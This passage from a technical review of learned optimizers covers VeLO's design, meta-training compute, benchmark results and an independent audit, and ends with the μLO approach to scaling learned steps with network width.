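The lower network outputs a direction and a magnitude, as before. VeLO also scales each tensor's step by a number from the LSTM, which acts as that tensor's learning rate, and by the overall size of the tensor's current weights. All else being equal, a tensor with weights twice as large moves twice as far.

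Some of the LSTM's inputs summarize the gradients in its tensor. Others carry information that Adam doesn't use at all, such as how much of the run is over. If $t$ is the current step and $T$ the planned total, VeLO computes

$$\tanh\big(10\,(t/T - s)\big)$$

for nine values of $s$ between 0.03 and 1.1. Each of these works as a soft switch. With $s = 0.8$, it stands at −0.96 when the run is 60% complete, at 0 when it is 80% complete and at 0.96 at the end. The LSTM can use these switches to shrink its steps late in a run, as people do with learning-rate schedules, but the user has to state the length of the run in advance.

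VeLO also takes the training loss as an input. It averages the loss over ten time spans and compares the averages, which gives values near −1 when the loss is falling, near 0 when it is flat and near 1 when training diverges. VeLO also takes the maximum of some processed features across all the tensors and adds it to each tensor's inputs, so the update to one layer can depend on the others.

On a TPU v3 chip, VeLO takes about 1.58 nanoseconds per weight per step, 46 times as long as SGD. Metz and colleagues extrapolated from timings on small matrices to estimate the overhead for PaLM, Google's language model with 540 billion weights. Training spread these weights over 3,072 chips, or about 176 million per chip, so VeLO would add about 0.3 seconds to a 17.6-second step, or roughly 2%. VeLO uses about twice as much memory as Adam.

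### A generator of small tasks

The 2020 optimizer learned from about 6,000 tasks. For VeLO, the team wrote a program that generates new tasks by picking a family and then drawing the details at random. The families are fully connected, convolutional and residual image classifiers, vision transformers, two kinds of autoencoder (networks that compress and reconstruct images), recurrent and transformer language models, and the training of smaller learned optimizers. A fully connected classifier, for example, has up to four hidden layers of 8 to 128 units, images 4 to 32 pixels wide and batches of 4 to 512. The image datasets are MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels, and the text comes from English Wikipedia and LM1B, a standard corpus.

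Tasks drawn this way can differ ten-thousandfold in the time they need per step, so a few slow ones could use most of the compute. To screen those out, the team timed about 10,000 tasks and trained small networks to predict the time per step from a task's description. Timing every candidate directly was impractical because compiling the code can take minutes, while the computation itself often takes seconds. The generator draws a time limit and keeps only tasks predicted to stay within it.

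The tightest limit, 20 microseconds per step, has a weight of 0.65. Limits of 100, 400 and 1,000 microseconds have weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. The weights add up to 1.1, so they are presumably relative. Language models, residual networks and learned optimizers appear only at limits of 100 microseconds or more, where they make up four of the nine families. With these settings, language modeling accounts for about one task in eleven. That share probably rose when the team later moved to larger tasks, but VeLO learned mostly from small image models.

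The generator also alters many tasks, a step the team calls task augmentation. The most common alteration resembles the Random Scaling that Lv and colleagues used in 2017. It multiplies the initial weights by a factor $c$, then divides them by $c$ before the model uses them. The model computes the same function, but a given update now has a different effect on it. Five out of seven tasks get some version of this rescaling, with factors as extreme as 0.001 or 1,000. One task in five trains on smaller batches, and one in five uses less precise arithmetic. In a few tasks, the gradients arrive up to eight steps late, as can happen when many machines train a model out of sync. A few others use noisy ES estimates of the gradients instead of backpropagation.

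### Whole runs, scored at the end

Persistent evolution strategies were available by then, but Metz and colleagues used plain ES and trained every perturbed copy to the end of its run. They chose this method because it is simple, rarely requires machines to exchange data, and can directly target the final training loss. Within each plus-and-minus pair, both copies started from the same weights and trained on the same batches, which removes most of the difference in their scores not caused by the perturbation.

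Full runs take a lot of compute. Early in meta-training, the team drew run lengths on a logarithmic scale between 200 and 20,000 steps, so the average was about 4,300. Each change to the meta-parameters combined results from 131,072 tasks. With one pair of runs per task, a single outer step took about 1.1 billion inner steps. The entire search calculated earlier from the settings in *Practical tradeoffs* needed 128 million.

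One task may have losses in the thousands and another in the hundredths, so in a plain average the first would determine nearly the whole meta-gradient. The team therefore rescaled each task's meta-gradient to length one before averaging, which gives every task equal weight. However, the outer loop then no longer minimizes any well-defined score, and with noisy estimates it can even move the wrong way. Suppose $\theta$ is a single number and a task's estimated derivative is 10 in one case out of ten and −1 in the other nine. The average is 0.1, so $\theta$ should go down. After rescaling, the estimates are 1 and −1, their average is −0.8, and $\theta$ goes up. The team also tried normalizing the losses with hand-written formulas, which worked worse.

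To save compute, meta-training used a curriculum that moved from small tasks and short runs to larger tasks and longer runs. In a small trial with a target run length of 2,000 steps, gradually lengthening the runs gave faster progress for the same compute than using 2,000 steps from the start.

One central chip held the current meta-parameters. Thousands of others, working independently, fetched a copy, trained models with perturbed versions and sent back meta-gradients, which the central chip averaged and used to update the meta-parameters with Adam. The meta-parameters might have changed many times by the time a long run finished, so the central chip discarded any result more than about ten updates old. This rule disproportionately discarded results from the slowest tasks, which were the ones most like real training runs.

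### Four phases and a rollback

The team had the resources for only one full-scale run. It changed the settings during the run, a practice it took from OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2. It dedicated about 100 accelerators to testing saved versions of the optimizer. The rescaling had left no single meta-loss to follow, so the team relied heavily on results from a set of 67 quick tasks. It often used the 10th percentile of those results because it cared more about decent performance across all tasks than great speed on a few.

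The first phase used the smallest tasks and lasted about 17 days, more than half of the run. The tests then began to show meta-overfitting, so in the second phase the team switched to mid-sized tasks. The team also changed how it grouped tasks, which cut the number per outer step to 40,960. After some test tasks began to diverge, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint for the third phase and doubled the batch to 81,920 tasks, which makes the meta-gradient less noisy.

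The optimizer still did badly on long runs, having never trained a model for more than 20,000 steps. In the fourth phase the team raised the maximum to 200,000 steps and made the tasks larger again. This slowed meta-training considerably but made results on long runs much better. The average run grew from about 4,300 steps to about 29,000, but half of the runs still ended before step 6,300 because run lengths were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

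Metz and colleagues call the procedure "relatively ad-hoc and not easily replicated". They published the code and the finished optimizer, but running the code would not reproduce the judgment calls they made during the month of training. The cluster added more variation, since other Google jobs could take chips away at any time, changing which meta-gradients arrived and how old they were. From a single run, we can't tell how much of VeLO's quality came from the compute, the interventions or luck. A second run on the same budget might have been clearly better or worse.

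### From chip time to arithmetic

A month has about 2.63 million seconds, so 4,000 TPU-months is

$$4{,}000 \times 2.63 \times 10^6 \approx 1.05 \times 10^{10} \text{ chip-seconds,}$$

or 333 years on one chip. The figure is probably on the high side. Metz and colleagues report between 1,000 and 4,000 chips over about four weeks, with slightly more than 4,000 at the peak. Only a cluster that stayed near its peak throughout would have used 4,000 TPU-months. One that averaged 2,500 chips for four weeks would have used about 2,300.

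The 4,000 TPU-month figure covers one search. It excludes the team's smaller earlier runs and two later experiments that used VeLO as the outer optimizer on about 4,000 machines. Those experiments lasted 1.2 and 3 days and together used about 550 more TPU-months.

How much arithmetic a chip did per second depends on its type. Most were chips that Google had designed for inference (running finished models) and that would otherwise have stood idle in data centers around the world. They came from three generations, which the team doesn't name. Jouppi (2021) lists peak speeds of 46 trillion operations per second for TPU v2, 123 trillion for TPU v3 and 138 trillion for TPU v4i. Of these, only the v4i is purely an inference chip. The first TPU was too, but its listed speed is for 8-bit integers, which are poorly suited to training. The v4i therefore probably did most of the computation. The full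 TPU v4, which according to Jouppi and Swing (2023) contains two v4i cores, reaches 275 trillion operations per second and can serve as an upper limit.

Those are speeds at full use, and VeLO's meta-training ran far below them. The team puts the use of the chips' matrix units below 10%. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) reports about 60% of peak speed for a large language model. The matrix units provide nearly all of a TPU's speed. Each TPU v4 core has 65,536 multipliers in its matrix units and only 2,048 arithmetic units in its vector unit, which handles other calculations. Even at full use, the vector unit would add only about 2% of the peak.

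A rough count shows why the matrix units were used so little. Google Cloud's *TPU v4* lists a memory speed of 1,200 gigabytes per second, so the chip has to perform about 230 operations on every byte it fetches to reach its peak. A learned rule like VeLO's performs about 380 operations per weight. For each weight, it moves about 44 bytes, because it reads the weight, its gradient and four running averages, and writes most of them back. That makes about 9 operations per byte. Small models with small batches are also a poor fit for hardware built around large matrix multiplications. Chips did no training while they compiled code for new tasks, which took about 40 minutes at startup.

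### The comparison with GPT-3

In *Celo2*, Moudgil and colleagues equate VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months with about ten times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At six operations per weight and token, its training took

$$6 \times 175 \times 10^9 \times 300 \times 10^9 \approx 3.15 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations.}$$

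The table shows what 4,000 TPU-months would amount to if every chip had been the same type. The last two columns are upper limits because actual use stayed below 10%.

| Chip | Operations at peak speed | Multiple of GPT-3 | Operations at 10% of peak | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1.5 | 4.8 × 10²² | 0.15 |
| TPU v3 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 0.41 |
| TPU v4i | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 0.46 |
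| TPU v4 | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 9.2 | 2.9 × 10²³ | 0.92 |

VeLO's meta-training would have taken ten times as much arithmetic as GPT-3's training only if all the chips were full TPU v4s running at top speed for the whole 4,000 months. At the reported utilization, it took less arithmetic than GPT-3's training whichever chip was used, and less than half as much if the chip was the v4i. If the cluster averaged 2,500 chips, all these figures fall by another 40%.

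Even measured by what else the chips could have trained, 4,000 TPU-months amounts to well under ten GPT-3s. At 60% of peak, training GPT-3 would take about 730 TPU-months on TPU v4 chips, so 4,000 would be enough to train five or six. On v4i chips, it would be enough for fewer than three, if they could run as efficiently. This is a fair way to measure what the chips' owner gives up, although Google's chips would otherwise have been idle.

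Independent estimates of how much arithmetic VeLO's training required are hard to find, and later papers tend to repeat the chip time. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023), an independent test of VeLO, gives the chip time as "over 4000 TPU months", which is more than the VeLO team's own account of its cluster supports.

Metz and colleagues write that learning an update rule takes around 100 million times as much compute as most supervised learning tasks. VeLO's chip time divided by 100 million is 105 seconds on one chip, so the typical task they had in mind must have been very small.

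The VeLO team also expected meta-training to need less compute over time. Neural architecture search, which looks for good network designs automatically, at first needed hundreds of accelerators, but its compute requirements later fell by several orders of magnitude. The team hoped for similar savings in meta-training from better curricula and from truncated methods such as persistent evolution strategies. Its small test problem, the same kind of 8 × 8 image classification that Huang and colleagues later used, needed only four TPUs for a couple of hours, about 1/365,000 of VeLO's chip time.

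## 2022 to 2023: what VeLO could do and what an independent test found

Metz and colleagues found that VeLO did extremely well on small models much like those used to meta-train it, but had mixed results on larger and less similar ones. In 2023 Rezk and colleagues ran it on four standard workloads and found that it reduced the training loss more slowly than Adam did.

### Speedups on 83 small tasks

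VeLOdrome, the VeLO team's main benchmark, has 83 tasks, each small enough to train on one accelerator in under an hour. They include image classifiers, autoencoders and language models.

The losses on these tasks have very different scales, so Metz and colleagues converted each result into a speedup over Adam. They trained every model with Adam for 300,000 steps at each of a range of constant learning rates. Let $A(t)$ be the lowest loss that any of these learning rates gives at step $t$, after averaging over random seeds and smoothing. If VeLO finishes its 10,000-step run with a loss of $\ell$, then

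$$\text{speedup} = \frac{t^*}{10{,}000}, \qquad \text{where } A(t^*) = \ell.$$

On one task, for example, Adam needed about 40,000 steps to match VeLO's final loss, a speedup of 4. The largest speedup this method can measure is 30, because Adam ran for 30 times as long as VeLO.

VeLO beat tuned Adam on all 83 tasks. It was more than 4 times as fast on about half of them and more than 16 times as fast on more than 14%. On every task, VeLO also beat 14 other hand-designed optimizers with tuned learning rates.

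The strongest competitor was NAdamW. The team tried 1,000 combinations of its learning rate, averaging constants, weight decay and other settings on each task, and lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve during each run. On more than 85% of the tasks, a single run of VeLO did better than the best of those 1,000 runs. VeLO compared worst with its competitors on a recurrent language model with a large vocabulary, where it still came second.

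### Why the speedups flatter VeLO

Every kind of model in the VeLOdrome benchmark also appears in VeLO's meta-training. The benchmark tasks are more conventional than the randomly generated meta-training tasks, but most differ from them only in details such as layer width. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether VeLO can handle new examples of familiar tasks.

Metz and colleagues also used some of the benchmark's tasks to guide changes to settings during meta-training, so the scores on those tasks are probably somewhat better than they would be on tasks that played no part in those decisions.

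The speedups are measured in training steps, and VeLO's steps take longer than Adam's. The team found that VeLO added anywhere from very little computation to twice as much as training itself requires. At the upper end, each step takes three times as long, which would cancel a threefold speedup. The team attributes most of the cases with high overhead to inefficient implementations, such as every chip storing all the weights and repeating the same optimizer computation.

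VeLO also benefits from learning-rate decay, which means taking smaller steps late in a run. It learned its own version of this, and its loss often falls steeply just before the planned last step. The speedup compares VeLO after this drop with Adam at a constant learning rate, which doesn't produce a similar drop.

Metz and colleagues repeated the comparison with stronger baselines, including RAdam (a variant of Adam that takes smaller steps early in training) and Adam with two schedules that lower the learning rate. On an extended set of 109 tasks, VeLO's median speedup fell from 3.25 to 2.18. Even these schedules lowered the learning rate slowly for such short runs. One cut it a thousandfold over 100,000 steps, so at step 10,000 it was still half its initial value. The search over NAdamW settings is a fairer test because the learning rate there did follow a full schedule.

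The 26 additional tasks include training unfamiliar kinds of models, training other learned optimizers, and training with gradients estimated by evolution strategies. With these included, VeLO is no longer ahead everywhere. The table gives speedups over tuned Adam. A value of 1.20 at the 10th percentile means the speedup was below 1.20 on one task in ten.

| Optimizer | Runs per task | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
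|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 1 | 7.10 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 3.25 |
| Learned optimizer of 2020 | 1 | 3.39 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| NAdamW, best from a ready-made list | 10 | 3.76 | 0.76 | 1.09 | 1.60 |
| Shampoo, best version and learning rate | 90 | 6.60 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 3.01 |
| NAdamW, best from a long search | 1,000 | 7.74 | 1.47 | 1.56 | 2.70 |

Shampoo is a hand-designed optimizer that, like Muon, uses the matrix structure of each layer's gradient. With 90 runs per task, it nearly matched VeLO's median.

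VeLO's speedup at the 5th percentile is only 0.03, which means that Adam needed about 300 steps to reach the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000. If we average the number of steps relative to Adam, which gives more weight to bad failures, VeLO scores 1.02 and the long NAdamW search scores 0.35, not counting the 999 runs the search discards. Metz and colleagues say the failures are concentrated in training other learned optimizers and in tasks that use evolution strategies. Both appeared in meta-training, though not often, so including a kind of task there didn't guarantee good results on it.

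### Larger models and unfamiliar tasks

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs machine-learning benchmarks, has a set of workloads for comparing optimizers. Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on six of them, all much larger than the meta-training tasks. Their baseline for each workload was the best of 20 Adam runs, with learning rate and weight decay drawn at random from ranges that the benchmark's organizers had already narrowed. In each run, the learning rate increased gradually at the start (warm-up) and then followed a cosine decay.

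| Workload | VeLO's final training loss against the best Adam run | Validation result |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Better | Much better |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | About equal | Much worse |
| Transformer, German–English translation | Better | About equal |
| DeepSpeech, speech recognition | Better | Much better |
| Conformer, speech recognition | About equal | About equal |
| Graph network, molecular properties (OGBG) | Worse, near the median Adam run | — |

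One run of VeLO was at least as good as the best of 20 runs of Adam on five of the six workloads. This is strong evidence of transfer, because meta-training had included no speech or translation tasks. Tuning Adam more reduced the gap. In a second experiment, the team chose from 100 Adam runs with wider tuning ranges, and Adam beat VeLO on translation.

When VeLO trained a ResNet-50, the network overfitted badly, fitting the training images but doing poorly on new ones. Meta-training had scored VeLO only on training loss, so it did not directly reward avoiding overfitting. However, VeLO can use information about overfitting when given it. In one experiment on a small network, the team fed VeLO the validation loss in place of the training loss. VeLO took smaller steps once overfitting began, and the network apparently overfitted less.

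Metz and colleagues also tried several kinds of model and training that were absent from meta-training:

- NeRF models learn a three-dimensional scene from photographs. On two scenes, VeLO was about as good as NAdamW with extensive tuning.
- MLP-Mixers classify images by mixing information between patches without attention or convolution. VeLO matched or beat extensively tuned NAdamW on two of them.
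- In knowledge distillation, a smaller network learns to imitate a larger one. VeLO beat the published baseline for a ResNet-50 at every run length tested, although for the longer runs the team had to use batches of about 65,000 images to keep the number of steps within VeLO's range.
- For a transformer with 200 million weights that learned to play 46 Atari games from recorded play, VeLO matched a tuned Adam.

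VeLO's most dramatic result came on a graph network that predicts the energies of crystals. After 46,000 steps, VeLO had a lower training loss than tuned Adam had after 184,000. But the VeLO-trained network did worse on test data than the Adam-trained one until the team capped the size of the gradients before passing them to VeLO. VeLO had done badly on the graph network in OGBG, so the type of architecture alone doesn't predict whether VeLO will work.

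### Where VeLO failed

VeLO's advantage shrank as models grew. On vision transformers trained on 900 million examples from Google's JFT-3B dataset, it matched or beat Adam for all the "Base" versions. It fell behind on the "Large" version, with about 300 million weights, and did clearly worse on ViT-H/14, with 650 million. The Adam baseline was hard to beat because researchers had tuned its settings and schedules by hand for over a year.

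VeLO's results on language models were mixed. When it trained a transformer with 100 million weights, many runs diverged because the weights, and with them the activations, grew until they caused numerical errors. Metz and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty on large weights to the loss. VeLO then beat Adafactor (an optimizer similar to Adam that uses less memory) with small batches but did worse than Adafactor with very large ones. In a separate test on a model with 300 million weights, VeLO did about as well as Adafactor with a tuned learning rate.

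On a model with 8 billion weights, VeLO was unstable even with the penalty. It also made less progress per step than an untuned Adafactor, even though VeLO's batches were four times as large. The team ran this experiment only once. The training software prevented VeLO from sharing information between layers, which it could do during meta-training. This may have hurt the results, but the same restriction applied to the 300-million-weight model, where VeLO kept up.

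According to Metz and colleagues, VeLO falls behind or even gets worse as models grow beyond roughly 500 million weights. Few of the meta-training tasks used models even 5% that size.

VeLO also gets worse relative to its baselines as runs approach 200,000 steps, the maximum in meta-training, and continues to get worse beyond that. On the crystal network, it was far better than tuned Adam for runs of up to about 150,000 steps. When the planned length was 200,000 steps or more, VeLO ended with a higher training loss than it had reached in shorter runs.

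VeLO also has trouble continuing a finished run. Every inner run in meta-training started from random weights and stopped at the planned step, so the optimizer never learned what to do afterwards. The team tested four ways of continuing on 620 tasks, splitting 20,000 steps between two runs:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep counting past the planned end | Worst of the methods on 52% of tasks; tends to diverge slowly |
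| Restart VeLO from scratch on the trained weights | Second worst; the loss often jumps and only partly recovers |
| Keep VeLO's memory but restart the step count | Best of the four on 25% of tasks |
| Keep VeLO's memory and raise the planned total | Best of the four on 49% of tasks |

The last method largely solves the problem. One uninterrupted run beat it on only 54% of the tasks.

VeLO has more trouble with a model that another optimizer has already trained, which is the usual starting point for fine-tuning. The team trained a small image classifier with Adam for 8,000 steps and then switched to VeLO for another 12,000. The loss jumped immediately after the switch. VeLO eventually did better than Adam would have if it had continued, but worse than VeLO did in 12,000 steps from random weights.

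VeLO's meta-training did not include reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of labeled examples. The team tried VeLO on Ant, a simulated four-legged body that has to learn to walk. With VeLO and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the body learned to walk but earned considerably less reward than with Adam at default settings. With VeLO and gradients from evolution strategies, it only learned to stand still.

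### An independent test against the clock

Rezk and colleagues presented their test of VeLO at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on failures of large pre-trained models. They used four MLCommons workloads, including OGBG. The VeLO team had compared final losses after a fixed number of steps, but Rezk and colleagues followed the MLCommons protocol, which measures how long each optimizer takes to reach a target set for each workload. VeLO's slower steps therefore worsen its score, and any improvement after it reaches the target doesn't count.

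To combine workloads that take different amounts of time, the protocol uses performance profiles. If optimizer $a$ takes time $t_{a,w}$ to reach the target on workload $w$, its ratio to the fastest optimizer on that workload is

$$r_{a,w} = \frac{t_{a,w}}{\min_b t_{b,w}}.$$

The fastest optimizer has a ratio of 1, and one that takes twice as long has a ratio of 2. An optimizer that never reaches the target has an infinite ratio. The profile $\rho_a(\tau)$ is the fraction of workloads on which optimizer $a$ has a ratio of at most $\tau$, and its score is the average height of this profile between 1 and some cutoff $r_{\max}$:

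$$\text{score}_a = \frac{1}{r_{\max}-1}\int_1^{r_{\max}} \rho_a(\tau)\, d\tau$$

Suppose there are four workloads and the cutoff is 4. An optimizer takes 1.5 times as long as the fastest on two workloads, takes 3 times as long on the third, and misses the target on the fourth. The first two workloads contribute $(4-1.5)/3 \approx 0.83$ each, the third $(4-3)/3 \approx 0.33$, and the fourth 0, so the average is 0.5.

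Rezk and colleagues calculated separate scores for reaching training and validation targets. On time to the training target, Adam scored 1.00 and VeLO scored 0.19. An optimizer can score 1.00 only if it is fastest on all four workloads. An optimizer that was fastest on one workload and missed the target on the other three would score 0.25, which is still higher than VeLO's score.

VeLO's validation scores were much better. Measured by time to the target, it scored 0.71, a version told to expect a shorter run scored 0.74, and NAdamW scored 0.49. One would expect the reverse from an optimizer meta-trained on training loss alone.

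Rezk and colleagues conclude from these results that VeLO doesn't reduce the training loss faster than its competitors and doesn't necessarily find better solutions. They also dispute the claim that it needs no tuning.

### Why the number of steps is a setting

When VeLO reduces its step size depends on the run length the user specifies. At step 5,000 of a planned 10,000, it will soon do so and bring the loss down, but if the planned run is 50,000 steps, the reduction comes later.

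This makes it hard to reach a given target quickly. Suppose VeLO can reach the target in 30,000 steps. If the user plans 20,000, the run ends above the target. If the user plans 100,000, VeLO may reach it only near the end, after more than three times as many steps as necessary. The user can find the right number only by trying several, as with a learning rate. Rezk and colleagues therefore call the number of steps a critical hyperparameter (a setting the user has to choose) that needs tuning for each problem.

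Metz and colleagues claim in the VeLO paper's abstract that VeLO needs no hyperparameter tuning, but in an appendix they describe the number of training steps as the "single hyperparameter" they leave to the user. This choice can affect the quality of the result as well as the training time. When they planned a longer run for their crystal network, they got a worse network.

However, Adam has much the same requirement when its learning rate follows a cosine schedule, because the schedule needs an end point. Adam's user has to choose the run length, the learning rate and usually the weight decay, and VeLO removes most of these choices. Specifying the number of steps isn't much of a burden for someone who has a fixed budget of steps and wants the lowest final loss. The shorter plan also made little difference to the validation scores (0.74 against 0.71).

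### How much weight the audit can bear

With only four workloads, each contributes up to 0.25 to a score, so VeLO's lead of 0.22 over NAdamW on validation could come from a single workload. Three workloads could account for at most 0.75 of Adam's 0.81 lead on training, so Adam must have reached the training target sooner on all four.

The baselines ran at default settings. This makes the comparison fair in one sense, because VeLO wasn't tuned either, apart from the choice of run length. But tuning would presumably have strengthened the baselines, which would increase Adam's advantage on training and might reverse VeLO's on validation. The weaker baselines may also explain why the results on OGBG differ. In the audit, VeLO was ahead on training loss, although Adam reached the target in less wall-clock time. In the VeLO team's own experiment, which compared VeLO with the best of 20 Adam runs,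 OGBG was VeLO's worst workload.

Rezk and colleagues ended the baselines' schedules at 75% of the benchmark's suggested number of steps, which gave the baselines a small advantage. If VeLO's schedule covers the full number and both optimizers reach the target only at the end of their schedules, VeLO takes 1.33 times as long. With a cutoff of 4, this would lower its score from 1.00 to 0.89. Rezk and colleagues don't state their cutoff, but it would have to be as low as about 1.4 for this difference alone to produce a score of 0.19.

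The audit doesn't contradict the VeLOdrome results, because it includes no small tasks. But it weakens the claim that VeLO trains large models faster, which the VeLO team had supported mainly with final losses after a fixed number of steps. VeLO could end up with a better model than Adam and still take longer to reach an easier target.

The VeLO team doesn't appear to have published a reply. Other independent tests are scarce, perhaps partly because VeLO is hard to use. It depends on JAX, a Google programming library that most researchers don't use. *Pylo*, which brings learned optimizers to the more popular PyTorch library, describes VeLO as still largely inaccessible to the wider community.

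### Which claims hold up

VeLO does transfer to new kinds of supervised learning. It worked on speech, translation and three-dimensional scenes without having been meta-trained on any of them. The evidence that it transfers to tasks with unusual gradients is much weaker. For example, when the team used VeLO to meta-train a new copy of itself, the copy improved at first but diverged after about 500 outer steps. When VeLO instead meta-trained the older 2020 design, the resulting optimizer kept improving and matched tuned Adam on more than half of the test tasks.

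VeLO was only partly successful with larger batches. For two small transformers, Metz and colleagues found that VeLO could use batches about ten times as large as hand-designed optimizers could before the extra examples stopped being worthwhile. It didn't have this advantage on the language models with 100 million weights. On the six MLCommons workloads, VeLO beat the best of 100 Adam runs on five when the batches were 8 times the normal size, but on only three when they were 32 times as large as normal.

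The results on batch size also matter for long runs, because a user can add up the gradients from several batches and apply VeLO once, taking fewer steps with larger batches. The team's released code includes a version that does this automatically for runs of more than 150,000 steps. This avoids the failure at long horizons without making VeLO itself any better at handling more steps, and it works only as long as VeLO can make good use of the larger batches.

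"No tuning" is a fair description of VeLO for small models trained from random weights over a known number of steps. It is not accurate for large language models, where the user has to choose a penalty on the weights, or when the goal is to reach a target as quickly as possible. Users who repeatedly train similar models can also tune VeLO itself by continuing its meta-training. The team did this on one small transformer for about five days on 16 accelerators, which raised the speedup over Adam from 3.2 to 4.2. Performance also generally improved by about 10% on a transformer four times as wide.

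VeLO's most serious limit is model size. The team varied the width of three kinds of network and kept each run at 10,000 steps. For transformers, VeLO kept a steady lead over tuned Adam, and with 10 million weights it reached a lower loss than Adam did with 100 million. For autoencoders and image classifiers, Adam caught up as the networks grew wider and in some cases overtook VeLO. Success at small widths therefore didn't reliably predict success at larger ones, even with the same architecture and data. *μLO* (2024) treats VeLO's limited meta-generalization as a known problem and addresses it by changing how learned optimizers handle width.

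## 2024 to 2025: transfer to wider networks and much cheaper meta-training

VeLO had trouble with wide networks, and few groups had the computing power to repeat its meta-training. Two overlapping teams, based mainly at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, tried to improve transfer by changing the optimizer's design. In *μLO* (posted in 2024, published at ICLR in 2026), Thérien, Joseph and colleagues adjusted the optimizer's steps to the width of the network. In *Celo* (2025), Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues meta-trained an update rule first, then a learning-rate schedule for it. The main meta-training runs in the two papers took between 24 and 250 hours on a single GPU.

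### Why wide networks need smaller steps

In a hidden layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j$. $W$ is usually initialized with random entries of variance $1/n$. If every input is either 1 or −1, the $n$ terms of the sum have random signs and mostly cancel, so $y_i$ has a size of about 1 at any width.

For a single training example, the effects of the weight updates add up instead of cancelling. The gradient of $W_{ij}$ is proportional to $x_j$, so the changes to the $n$ weights feeding $y_i$ line up with the inputs. If each weight moves by 0.001, $y_i$ changes by $0.001n$. The table compares this with a step proportional to $1/n$.

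| Width $n$ | Fixed step | Change in $y_i$ | Step of $0.128/n$ | Change in $y_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.001 | 0.128 |
| 1,024 | 0.001 | 1.02 | 0.000125 | 0.128 |
| 8,192 | 0.001 | 8.2 | 0.0000156 | 0.128 |

A step that is reasonable at width 128 changes the output by eight times the output's original size at width 8,192. In real training the examples differ, so the updates only partly line up with the inputs. The proof in *μLO* assumes that they line up enough for the change in output to keep growing in proportion to $n$.

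The maximal update parametrization, or μP, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu proposed in 2021, is a set of scaling rules based on this argument. It sets the initial weights and the size of the updates so that every layer changes as much as possible without diverging, at any network width. Yang and colleagues later used it to tune Adam's learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one. A learned optimizer needs the same kind of transfer, but for hundreds or more learned parameters.

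### Dividing the learned step by the width

The 197-parameter rule from *Practical tradeoffs* rescales its inputs, so its output is about the same size at every network width. None of its 39 inputs gives the width, so the rule has no direct way to learn that wider networks need smaller steps, however much compute goes into meta-training.

Thérien and colleagues put the correction in by hand. For a weight $w$ in a hidden layer with $n$ inputs, the update becomes

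$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{1}{n}\,\alpha_W\,\lambda_1\, d\, e^{\lambda_2 m}$$

Here $d$ and $m$ are the direction and magnitude from the learned network, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are small constants. The factor $\alpha_W$ is the learning rate that VeLO's upper network sets for each tensor; in the simpler rule it is always 1. Other layers need different treatment:

| Layer | Variance of initial weights | Layer's output | Learned step |
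|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 / number of inputs | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden | $1/n$ | Unchanged | Divided by $n$ |
| Output | 1 | Divided by $n$ | Unchanged |

The input layer needs no correction because the number of pixels in an image doesn't grow with the width of the network. In the output layer, the network itself divides the sum by $n$, so if $n$ weights each move by 0.001, their combined effect is 0.001 instead of $0.001n$.

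The team applied the same scaling to VeLO's architecture after proving that the outputs of its LSTM don't depend on width either. VeLO multiplies each step by the size of the tensor's current weights. The team removed this multiplication because they start the output layer at zero, and the multiplication would keep it there.

μP may not be the best choice. The paper cites work by Everett and colleagues (2024), who found that the standard parametrization with a separate learning rate for each layer can outperform it. Nobody had settled which scheme suits learned optimizers best.

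### Equal compute, with and without the scaling

The main μLO optimizer was meta-trained on one kind of task, classifying 32 × 32 pixel ImageNet pictures with fully connected networks. The networks had three layers and widths of 128, 512 or 1,024, and inner runs lasted at most 1,000 steps. According to the 2025 version of *μLO*, meta-training took 5,000 outer steps and 103 hours on one A6000 GPU, about 1/28,000 of VeLO's chip time. Meta-training μVeLO took 250 hours.

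A shorter meta-training run for μLO, using only width 128, took just 8 hours. The resulting optimizer did worse than the main version on wide networks and in runs of 5,000 steps, so variety in meta-training was still necessary even with the scaling rule.

For comparison, the team meta-trained both architectures in the standard parametrization, on the same tasks and with the same compute. They then trained networks of many widths for 5,000 steps each. On the ImageNet task from meta-training, the standard version of the simple rule diverged at widths above 2,048, while μLO reached lower losses as the networks grew. Changing the image size to 64 × 64 made the standard version diverge at width 512, which was well within its meta-training range.

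The comparison with hand-designed optimizers covers five kinds of task: three fully connected image classifiers, a vision transformer and a transformer language model. The table gives the average rank of each of the six optimizers by training loss (1 is best) at the largest width tested for each task.

| Optimizer | After 1,000 steps | After 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| μLO | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| μVeLO | 1.8 | 2.0 |
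| Adam with μP | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| AdamW | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Simple learned rule, standard | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| VeLO architecture, standard | 5.0 | 5.8 |

The scaling moved both learned optimizers from the bottom of the table to the top. This is strong evidence that the scaling works, because the compute and the meta-training tasks were the same.

The evidence for a lead over Adam is weaker. Ranks don't show how large the differences are, and three of the five tasks closely resemble the meta-training tasks. On the widest transformers, the μ-versions beat or nearly matched the best hand-designed optimizer. Thérien and colleagues tried more than 500 settings of each Adam variant on every task, but only at width 1,024 and for 1,000 steps. They acknowledge that they didn't retune AdamW at each width, which would have made it a stronger competitor.

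### Deeper networks and longer runs

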